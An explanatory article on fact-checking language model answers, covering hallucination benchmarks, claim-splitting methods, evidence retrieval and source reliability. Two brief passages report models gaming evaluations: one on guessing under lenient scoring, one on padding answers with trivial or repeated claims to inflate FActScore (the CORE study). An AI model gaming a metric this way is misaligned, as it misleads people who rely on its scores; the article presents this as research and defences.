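# Checking the Factual Accuracy of Language Model Answers with Automated Tools and Human Judgement

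## What it means to check a language model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, and many people now ask them for facts about law, health, history or the news. Their answers read well whether or not they are true. Checking an answer means splitting it into single statements, called claims, and finding out which ones the evidence supports. A careful reader can do this by hand, and software, usually called a checker, can do part or all of it.

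### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Training software gives the model part of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the parameters capture statistical patterns in how people write, along with a good deal of what people know. To answer a question, the model computes these probabilities again, the software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model further to follow instructions, and many products add a search tool that gives the model its results as extra text.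 The model still produces its answer one token at a time, and no step in that procedure checks the finished sentence against the facts.

Language models often produce true sentences, because on well-covered subjects most of the training text agrees and is right. But the text also contains errors, and *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, begins its account of the problem there. Rare facts are a separate difficulty. A model whose training text mentioned a minor politician only a handful of times will still assign the highest probability to some year of birth, and a sentence with the wrong year reads as smoothly as one with the right year. Content that a model states as fact but that is false or has no basis in its sources is commonly called hallucination.

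A language model can get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training text. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of four tests from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 2,104 short questions to models that had no web access. The answers are all in Wikipedia, which was almost certainly part of every model's training text. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, got 76.4% right, and Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6%.

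Kalai and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, argue that models guess instead of admitting they don't know because of the way developers score them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC take up this argument in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. If the test instead takes away a point for a wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing is better than declining only when *p* is above one half. Most tests have not penalised wrong answers, and developers optimise their models for those tests.

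### Truth, grounding and half-truths

A language model's training text ends at some date, so its answers can be out of date, and search only partly fixes this. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 whether bird flu was a reason to worry, the answer mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford. The source was a BBC article from 2006. If the article reports such a trial, as it presumably does, Copilot's statement matches its source but is false because the information is old.

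Agreement with a given document is called grounding, and it is different from truth about the world. An answer can also be true without being grounded. One of the four FACTS tests gives the model a document and tells it to answer from that document alone, so a model that adds a correct fact from memory breaks the instruction. Being good at one doesn't make a model good at the other. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the memory questions and 36% on grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. A checker tests for grounding or truth depending on what it compares the answer with, so a tool that uses only the cited page would have accepted the vaccine trial.

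Statements can also be wrong to different degrees. The EBU and BBC give an example of a plain falsehood from Perplexity, an AI search assistant, which said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. The statement about the vaccine trial was once true but is now outdated, and a checker can only catch the error by looking at dates. A misleading statement is harder to identify. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot combined the dispute over the gesture with his resignation as a presidential adviser in a way that suggested one had caused the other. Both the dispute and the resignation had happened, so a tool that checked each separately might well find nothing wrong.

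### Verdicts, misses and false alarms

In late May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. Francis had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but ChatGPT named Francis and added three details about him. A checker might compare this answer with a news report on the election of Leo XIV and a short biography which mentions that Francis came from Argentina and became pope in March 2013.

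| Claim in the answer | In reality | Verdict on these two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Francis is the current pope | False (outdated) | Contradicted |
| He became pope in March 2013 | True | Supported |
| He is the first pope from Latin America | True | Not settled |
| He is the first Jesuit pope | True | Not settled |

A checker can give three verdicts, which Rahman and colleagues call supported, refuted and inconclusive. "Not settled", their "inconclusive", means that the evidence found doesn't decide the claim. The biography gives the man's country but has nothing on earlier popes or on his order, so the claims about those were not settled. A better search would have found support for both.

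A checker can miss a false claim, as it would have here if it had found only an article from 2024, or raise a false alarm by flagging a true one. Whether the last two rows count as false alarms depends on how the tool treats unsettled claims. A tool that highlights every unsupported claim flags three of the four claims, two of them needlessly. A tool that highlights only contradicted claims raises no false alarms on this answer, but it also misses invented details that no web page contradicts, and invented details are often like this.

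Automated checkers in working software commonly miss errors and report errors that aren't there. In the FACTS test on questions about images, a language model judges whether an answer contains a contradiction. Cheng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. If the annotators were right, the model missed 22% of the contradictions, and 37% of the ones it reported were false alarms.

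The last basic quantity is the base rate, the share of claims that are false. In the answer about the Pope, it is one in four. The base rate matters because when few claims are false, even a good checker can flag more true claims than false ones.

### How often current models are wrong

Published figures for how often language models' answers have problems differ by a factor of fifty or more. The best-known comes from a study by the EBU and BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorial slant. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

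The 45% figure covers significant problems of any kind, though it is often mistaken for the share of false answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31% of answers, there was a significant problem such as a missing source, a source that could not be verified, or a cited page that did not contain the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for every other assistant. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

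The choice of question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing, and in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters have an interest in the results, since in the same document they demand more control over how AI companies use their content. The models are also old by now, as ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time. Among the answers the BBC checked, the share with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, although the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

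The most recent figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company released in October 2026. It measures recall on questions from business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, and software. Under the scoring rules that Artificial Analysis (2025) set out when it launched the first version, a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This denominator is unusual, so it helps to convert the rate to the share of all questions that a model got wrong.

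| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

The company gives the hallucination rate and net score for Carbon, and the share of correct answers and net score for Fable. The other entries are calculated from these figures, with some rounding. Fable answered a larger share of the questions correctly than Carbon, and no model in the test had a higher share. But roughly a quarter of the answers Fable gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon, so a person using Fable has more to check.

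A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the test, 4%, but its net score is not among the three best, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can hardly contain much factual knowledge. Successive models from one developer can show the same tradeoff. Anthropic published its own tests of Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card, and reports there that the new version declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did when it has no sources to consult. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

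Models score similarly on other tests of memory. Anthropic's Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, which are short and have one checkable answer, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. On a multilingual test with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the same model got only 12.1% wrong, largely because it answered "unsure" to 55.2%. The leading FACTS scores in March 2026 were 79% for memory, 86% with a web search tool and 76% for grounding in a document, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

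All of these tests are deliberately hard. Cheng and colleagues kept a memory question only if five other models had all failed it, and a search question only if Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer it without searching. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the latest version of its test, and most scores dropped although no model had got worse. Such tests rank models well, but their scores are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

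OpenAI has tried to measure something closer to that, using thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. AIgazine reports from the system card for GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Much of the gap may arise because the first figure is a share of claims and the second a share of responses. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with seven claims has a chance of 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%, of containing at least one falsehood. OpenAI's figures deserve some caution because the company tested its own product, a machine did the grading, and the report is second-hand. Still, an error rate near 1% of claims in everyday use is compatible with one near 25% of answers on difficult recall, and a checker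 may encounter both.

### What a checker does, and two theses about it

Most checkers work in stages. A checker first splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that no evidence could settle, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, it looks for evidence in a document supplied by the user or on the web, where it must also decide which sources are reliable enough to use. It then compares the claim with the passages it found and gives one of the three verdicts. If the answer has citations, the checker can test whether each cited page exists (models sometimes invent them) and whether it contains what the answer attributes to it. Finally, it shows the user the result, often as coloured highlights with links. An error at any stage affects the stages after it. If a claim is split badly, the checker searches for the wrong evidence, and if the page it finds is outdated, even a careful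 comparison produces a confident but wrong verdict.

One view is that an automated checking tool needs testing both on its own and with users. Testing it on its own means running it on claims already known to be true or false and counting its misses and false alarms. Testing it with users means measuring how accurately people judge answers when they have the tool. The argument for doing both is that the results may differ. Users can ignore correct flags or accept a verdict just because the software gave it, so a tool that makes few errors may still leave them no better at telling true from false. One objection is that user studies are slow and expensive, and would be unnecessary if a tool's accuracy on its own predicted how much it helps users.

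The other thesis is that software should filter the material and an educated human should make the final judgement, where an educated human is someone with the subject knowledge or verification skill to judge a claim and its sources. Software is needed because nobody can read all the web pages that bear on a long answer. Usually the tool settles the easy claims and sends the rest to a person. This rests on the empirical assumption that the person's decision is more accurate than the verdict it replaces. A reviewer who accepts every verdict, or who overturns right verdicts as often as wrong ones, adds expense without improving accuracy.

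## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A single verdict on a long answer is of little use, because the reader needs to know which statement is wrong. The usual approach, which researchers call "decompose-then-verify", is to split the answer into claims and have a checker judge each one separately. If the splitting software drops a statement, nobody checks it.

### One answer, step by step

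Suppose someone asks an assistant why Pluto is no longer a planet and gets three sentences, all of them factually correct:

1. Few decisions in astronomy have been as sad as Pluto's demotion in 2006.
2. The International Astronomical Union reclassified it as a dwarf planet that year because it had not cleared its orbit of other bodies.
3. It is the largest known dwarf planet by diameter, although Eris has more mass.

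The steps below come from Claimify, a Microsoft Research program described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025). At each step, Claimify gives a language model one sentence, some of the surrounding text and the user's question.

The model first picks out what can be checked. No evidence can settle how sad a decision was, so the model shortens the first sentence to "Pluto's demotion came in 2006". It drops any sentence with nothing checkable in it. This step can remove a lot of text. Annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

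Next the model clears up ambiguity. It replaces "it" with "Pluto" and "that year" with "2006". A sentence like "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" is harder, because it could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If most readers would agree on the meaning from the surrounding text, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking a claim that the answer may not have made, but leaves some text unchecked.

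Finally, the model splits what remains into single claims and adds the context each one needs to be understood on its own, which researchers call decontextualisation. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets because an inference is less reliable than the answer's own words.

| Careful split | Careless split | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The International Astronomical Union reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006 | The union reclassified it that year | Too vague to search for |
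| The union reclassified Pluto because it had not cleared its orbit of other bodies | Pluto had not cleared its orbit of other bodies | The reason goes unchecked |
| Pluto is the largest known dwarf planet by diameter | Pluto is the largest known dwarf planet | False if "largest" refers to mass |
| Eris has more mass than Pluto | Eris has mass | Trivially true |

If the claim leaves out "by diameter", a checker could easily find a page that calls Eris the largest dwarf planet and wrongly mark a true statement as false. "Eris has mass" would be true even if the answer had got the comparison backwards, so checking it would not catch that mistake. The first sentence of the answer adds no new claim to the list, since its only checkable part repeats the claim about 2006.

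It is hard to tell in advance how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a checker who finds that he opposes regulating AI might call it false. They therefore propose writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions, and seeing whether the verdicts differ. Their figures, added together, show that the verdicts differed for between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims across four extraction programs and two search engines. That is a large share, though some of the differences may come from running two separate searches.

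A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. If an answer calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies and the software shortens this to "Miller is an architect", the checker may mark the claim as supported because it found a page about John Miller, who designs buildings.

### From atomic facts to qualifiers

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this kind of splitting popular. It breaks a biography written by a language model into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. VeriScore, introduced in 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could support or refute, and it keeps the dates, places and other modifiers that atomic facts often leave out.

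Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, used the FActScore and VeriScore methods to split up a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. FActScore's method produced eight claims, including "There are concerns about the aircraft's engine", which doesn't name the aircraft. VeriScore's produced five claims that all named the jet, but it left out the final sentence, which was about the jet's success depending on "a variety of factors". Hu and colleagues count this as an omission, but that is debatable because a checker could hardly look up such a claim.

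Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on the Copilot answers. SAFE uses FActScore's prompt to split an answer into claims, then rewrites the claims in a separate step. DnD splits and rewrites the claims in one prompt.

| Program | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content covered | Sentences without factual claims correctly skipped |
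|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the answer, but they leave out 44% of the checkable content, which is therefore never checked. DnD covers the most content, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the answer. The last column is a little unfair to SAFE and DnD, whose prompts don't include instructions for sentences with nothing to check. Metropolitansky and Larson were also testing their own program, Claimify, by criteria they chose, and a language model did most of the grading. They didn't measure how often Claimify recognises ambiguity correctly.

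Systems from 2026 mostly try to keep claims small without losing context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes all of it false. RefChecker, from 2024, splits it into separate three-part facts, one of which is just that France has a population of 64.5 million. TriQua stores that core fact with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The checker assesses all three together but marks which part is wrong, so an error in the year leaves the other two supported.

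Liu and colleagues tested the three methods on 157 biographies in which people had already marked each fact. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they used, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. These differences between methods are small, and the human scores are based on atomic facts, which suits a method that counts small parts.

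*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses lost connections between claims by prompting the model to identify the relationships within a sentence before splitting it. This should help with a "because" like the one in the Pluto answer. The model can also stop, as in Claimify, and here the result is "Cannot be decontextualized". *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a list of claims: each claim makes at most one assertion, the list covers the whole sentence, every person or thing in the sentence appears in the list, and no two claims are near-paraphrases.

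A language model may correct an error while rewriting a claim. If an answer says Pluto was demoted in 2005, a model that learned the right year in training might write 2006 in the claim, and the checker would then pass a wrong answer. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), avoids this by copying claims word for word. But copying alone doesn't explain what words like "it" and "that year" refer to. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that headaches are a common side effect of "this treatment", which is useless as a search query because it doesn't name the treatment.

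When researchers check by hand how current systems split answers into claims, they find few serious errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check of 410 claims from 15 responses. All but one were faithful to the response, 13 needed more context, and three claims were missing. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 text segments had a problem, and in five of those the problem was a slight change of meaning. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Both samples are small, and both groups of researchers were checking their own pipeline.

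### When splitting helps the verdict and when it hurts

Splitting an answer faithfully doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Hu and colleagues gave the same texts, whole and split, to checkers that ranked, from weakest to strongest, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. For a split text, they combined the scores of the claims into one verdict.

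| Text | Checker | Whole | VeriScore split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Their explanation is a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, let *e* be the chance that a search brings in misleading evidence, and let *E* be the combined noise from splitting the text and running many searches. Splitting text of complexity *k*₀ into claims of complexity *k*₁ changes accuracy by

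*A*(*k*₁)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*₀)(1 − *e*).

If *E* were 15% and *e* were 5% (invented figures), splitting would raise the overall accuracy of a weak checker, one that is right on 60% of whole texts and 75% of single claims, from 57% to about 64%. It would lower the overall accuracy of a strong checker, one that is right on 85% of whole texts and 88% of single claims, from about 81% to 75%. The strong checker could already handle whole texts, so splitting helps it only slightly while adding noise.

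Hu and colleagues then varied both the length of the text and the number of claims. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. For a single sentence, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it was 0.62 without splitting, rose to a peak of 0.73 with six claims, and fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences, so splitting each sentence into several atomic facts is probably too fine if the aim is one verdict on the whole text.

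They also examined cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The lists of claims had lost context or logical connections, used vague references, broken simple facts into redundant pieces or changed the meaning. When a language model checked the claims for these errors and revised them, accuracy on ChatGPT responses split with the FActScore method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, so bad splits had evidently caused much of the loss in accuracy.

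The checkers in that study are old, but 2026 results for short texts are similar. Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence with each claim, so the checkers did not have to search for it. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had an F1 of 86.2% on unsplit claims and 85.9% when TriQua split them. The smaller model's F1 fell further, from 87.6% to 83.5%. One reason for the lower scores is that a claim counts as unsupported if the checker rejects any part of it. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true parts, independently of one another, it will reject a true claim with five parts about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

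*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting increased time and cost by a factor of two to four without consistently improving accuracy, and it advises against splitting until there is a clear benefit.

Whether splitting helps may depend on the evidence supplied with each claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the passages relevant to each. Splitting improved the verdict on a rumour when each small claim came with its own passages. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdict worse. The improvement also depended on reliable verdicts for the small claims. Leaving a claim unsettled harmed the final verdict less than giving it a confident wrong label.

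This may be why studies of numerical claims disagree. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved F1 by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it lowered accuracy, mainly because some of the smaller questions led the model away from the central point. Boonsanong and colleagues found that removing the splitting step from a complete tool that searches the web made its performance much worse. Of the 30 errors they traced in the tool, they attributed 8 to bad claims, 16 to poor evidence and 6 to wrong judgements.

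It's often better not to split a short statement if the checker is strong. Long answers still need splitting to show readers where the error is, and each claim then needs its own search.

### Padding an answer with easy claims

If a tool reports the share of supported claims, a model can raise its score by making trivial or repeated claims. An answer that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets 100%. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model to write biographies full of such claims. Its ordinary biographies scored 54% on FActScore, the trivial ones 83% and the repetitive ones 78%. Even GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, reached 82% with trivial biographies.

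Their remedy is a filter applied between splitting and checking. It gives each claim *c* a weight of −log *P*(*c* | *H*), where *H* is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". A claim that is nearly certain given *H* has a weight close to zero. The filter then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. With the filter, the ordinary biographies still scored 50%, but the trivial ones dropped to 36% and the repetitive ones to 22%. GPT-2's trivial biographies scored under 1%.

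Duplicate claims can also appear when nobody is trying to inflate the score, because decontextualisation adds the same background to many claims. *DnDScore* (2024) describes this in a biography of the rapper Dr. Dre. Removing the duplicates changed most methods' scores by no more than two percent, but the change was almost four percent for a method that adds context before splitting. Padding is mainly a danger when developers train a model to score well, as some researchers have already done.

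### Omissions and false impressions

All these methods start from the sentences in an answer, so they can't flag important information that the answer leaves out. Suppose a person who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen for back pain. The answer includes the claims that ibuprofen relieves pain, reduces inflammation and is available without a prescription. A checker would pass all three claims because they are true, but the answer omits that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

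A score based on the share of supported claims even favours such answers, because a short answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Some developers have also tried to measure completeness. Liu and colleagues explain that SAFE and VeriScore set a target number of facts and consider how close an answer comes to it, while VeriFact, from 2025, compares the answer with a list of reference facts from people and language models. Somebody has to choose the target or write the list, and Liu and colleagues left both methods out of TriQua because they add subjectivity. A target number also wouldn't help the person on warfarin, since an unimportant fact about ibuprofen would count as much as the warning.

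Splitting an answer into claims also removes its emphasis. An answer may open with the claim that a drug halves the risk of a disease and mention only in its last line that the risk falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Both claims are true, and a list gives them equal weight regardless of where they appeared in the answer.

True claims can also add up to a false impression, as in Copilot's answer about Elon Musk's gesture and his resignation. Carefully designed software can extract and check the claim that one event caused the other if the answer states it, but not if the answer only puts the two events side by side. A checker could try to write down what the answer implies and check that too. ClaimDecomp, a collection of political claims from 2022, includes implied claims, but as Akhter and colleagues point out, its creators worked backwards from explanations that journalists had already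 written, which a checker doesn't have for a new answer.

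## Finding evidence and deciding which sources count as reliable

A bad search can make a checker much less accurate. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a language model judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that people had checked against the web. It got 38% right when given three passages from a single keyword search, and 87% right when given the evidence supplied in the collection.

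### From a claim to a few passages

The tool that Boonsanong and colleagues built searches the web for evidence on claims such as "Pluto is the largest known dwarf planet by diameter". A language model turns the claim into a Google search query. The software then downloads the top-ranked pages, extracts their text and finds the sentence in each page that best matches the query, along with a few sentences from either side. The model that gives the verdict receives only these extracts.

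In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) used each claim as its own search query and gave GPT-4o only the titles, links and snippets of the top five results. This keeps the input short, but a snippet can easily leave out a date or a condition.

The wording of a query also affects what evidence a search finds. Searching for a false claim in its own words tends to return pages that repeat it, while a query such as "largest dwarf planet by diameter" leaves the answer open. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for checking answers found by search, lets the model use an answer's explanation to come up with queries but not as evidence, since the answer could then be used to confirm itself.

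There are two common ways to rank passages. Keyword methods such as BM25 count the words that a passage shares with the query and give rare words more weight. They can miss a sentence like "Pluto is 2,377 km across, about 50 km more than Eris", which contains neither "largest" nor "diameter". Embedding models instead turn the query and the passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *p*, and compare their directions:

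similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

A value near 1 means that the two texts probably have similar meanings. When Boonsanong and colleagues swapped ranking methods in their tool, its F1 on text from ChatGPT was 0.46 with BM25, 0.59 with an older embedding model and 0.84 with the two best embedding models. But a passage can be close in topic and still be useless as evidence. For a claim about Java tea as a diuretic, the tool once retrieved a sentence about the many types of unflavoured black tea. Some systems therefore combine keyword and embedding search and have another model rerank the results.

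Using more passages improved the tool's verdicts, while including more of the text around each passage made little difference. Some pages never reach the ranking stage because the website blocks automated downloads or the software fails to extract the text.

### Searching again or stopping

If the first search doesn't settle a claim, checkers that work as agents can try a different query, much as a person would. In *FIRE* (2024), the model reads the claim and the evidence so far, then either gives a verdict or writes one more query, which must target information it doesn't yet have. When it reaches the maximum number of steps, the software requires a final answer of "factual" or "not factual", even if the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

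*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* compares an agent of this kind with a single search, on AVeriTeC and on 55 claims from a collection about the climate.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct | ClimateCheck, correct |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Agent that can search again | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence supplied | 87.3% | 70.9% |

These percentages amount to six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck, so the samples are too small to conclude much about the agent. Its second search also returned eight passages instead of three, and the extra text alone may explain the gain on AVeriTeC. The gap between the agent and the supplied evidence on AVeriTeC is much larger, at 25 claims.

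Extra searches soon stop helping. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), McCleary and Ghawaly found that a search agent's accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. The same review notes that small models running FIRE kept writing nearly identical queries, and that forcing them to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy.

An agent can also decide not to search. The method in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures how certain the model is about a claim and how consistent its reasoning is. If both are high, the model gives a verdict from memory. If both are low, an agent searches repeatedly, and in mixed cases the system runs a targeted search. This saves money, but a model that learned a popular error in training may well be certain and consistent about it. If the same model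 wrote the answer, the check would rely on the same memory as the answer itself.

### The open web

The open web covers the most claims and has the least quality control. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, studied what assistants cite when they search it. They tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, putting each claim to each assistant in six wordings. The claims covered health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They then looked up the cited websites, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 8,000 sites.

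| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible | Not credible | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

About one in fifty of the sources GPT-5 cited was not credible, but it cited so many that roughly one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. The percentages in the two middle columns leave out unrated websites, so they may make an assistant that cites obscure pages look more reliable than it is. A citation also doesn't prove that the assistant believed the page, since it might have cited the page to reject its claims.

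When the user wanted to verify the claim, 1.8% of GPT-4o's sources were non-credible, compared with 2.7% when the user already believed it, though the margins of error overlap. When GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% otherwise. But it switched automatically, and in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may also have differed from the rest.

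### A list of approved publishers

A checker can avoid much of this by searching only sources that someone has vetted. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, released such a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, in June 2026. The news site Straight Arrow reports that the chatbot draws on about 12,000 sources, of which 6,000 are news websites and the rest include state and local governments, think tanks and universities. NewsGuard says it has rated 36,000 news sources since 2018. According to CNN's Stelter, in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem*, the chatbot also uses the company's catalogue of more than 64,000 false claims.

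All these figures come from the company. NewsGuard refused to give Straight Arrow the list of news sites, which it regards as its intellectual property, so outsiders can't check what is on it. Neither Straight Arrow nor Stelter reports an independent test of the chatbot's accuracy. Straight Arrow asked the chatbot for the top story of the day and got ten citations, compared with two from Gemini and one from Copilot, but a citation count is weak evidence that the answer was right. Straight Arrow is also one of the chatbot's sources and has a perfect rating from NewsGuard.

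### A closed expert database

CHECK, a system for medical answers, draws on a much narrower pool of evidence. For *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) downloaded about 520,000 trial records from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of clinical trials. They then used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to rewrite the technical records as structured summaries, including outcomes and side effects for the 68,152 trials that had reported results.

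To check a statement, a model assesses separately whether the statement and its opposite follow from the database. CHECK labels the statement a fact if only the statement follows, a hallucination if only the opposite follows, and a "coverage gap" if neither does. If both follow, CHECK records a judgement error, which may point to a contradiction in the database. A second program estimates whether an answer is a hallucination without using the database, based on the probabilities that several language models assign to the answer's words. CHECK sends the answer to a person if the two methods disagree or the database has a gap.

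Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues asked Llama 15 questions about each of 100 trials, giving it three different amounts of information.

| What Llama could read | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full raw record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Structured summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The hundredfold reduction in hallucinations they describe, from 31% to 0.3%, comes from comparing a model given only the title of a trial with one given a summary of it. The same Llama model also wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers against those summaries. The 0.3% therefore measures grounding, meaning how well the answers match the summaries. If Llama had misread a record while summarising it, the answer and the database would contain the same mistake and CHECK would label it a fact. People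 reviewed samples of the summaries and the verdicts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The raw record is a fairer comparison for an ordinary search tool, and with it Llama hallucinated in only 3.6% of answers. The researchers thought the coverage gaps in that row were mostly true details that the summaries had left out.

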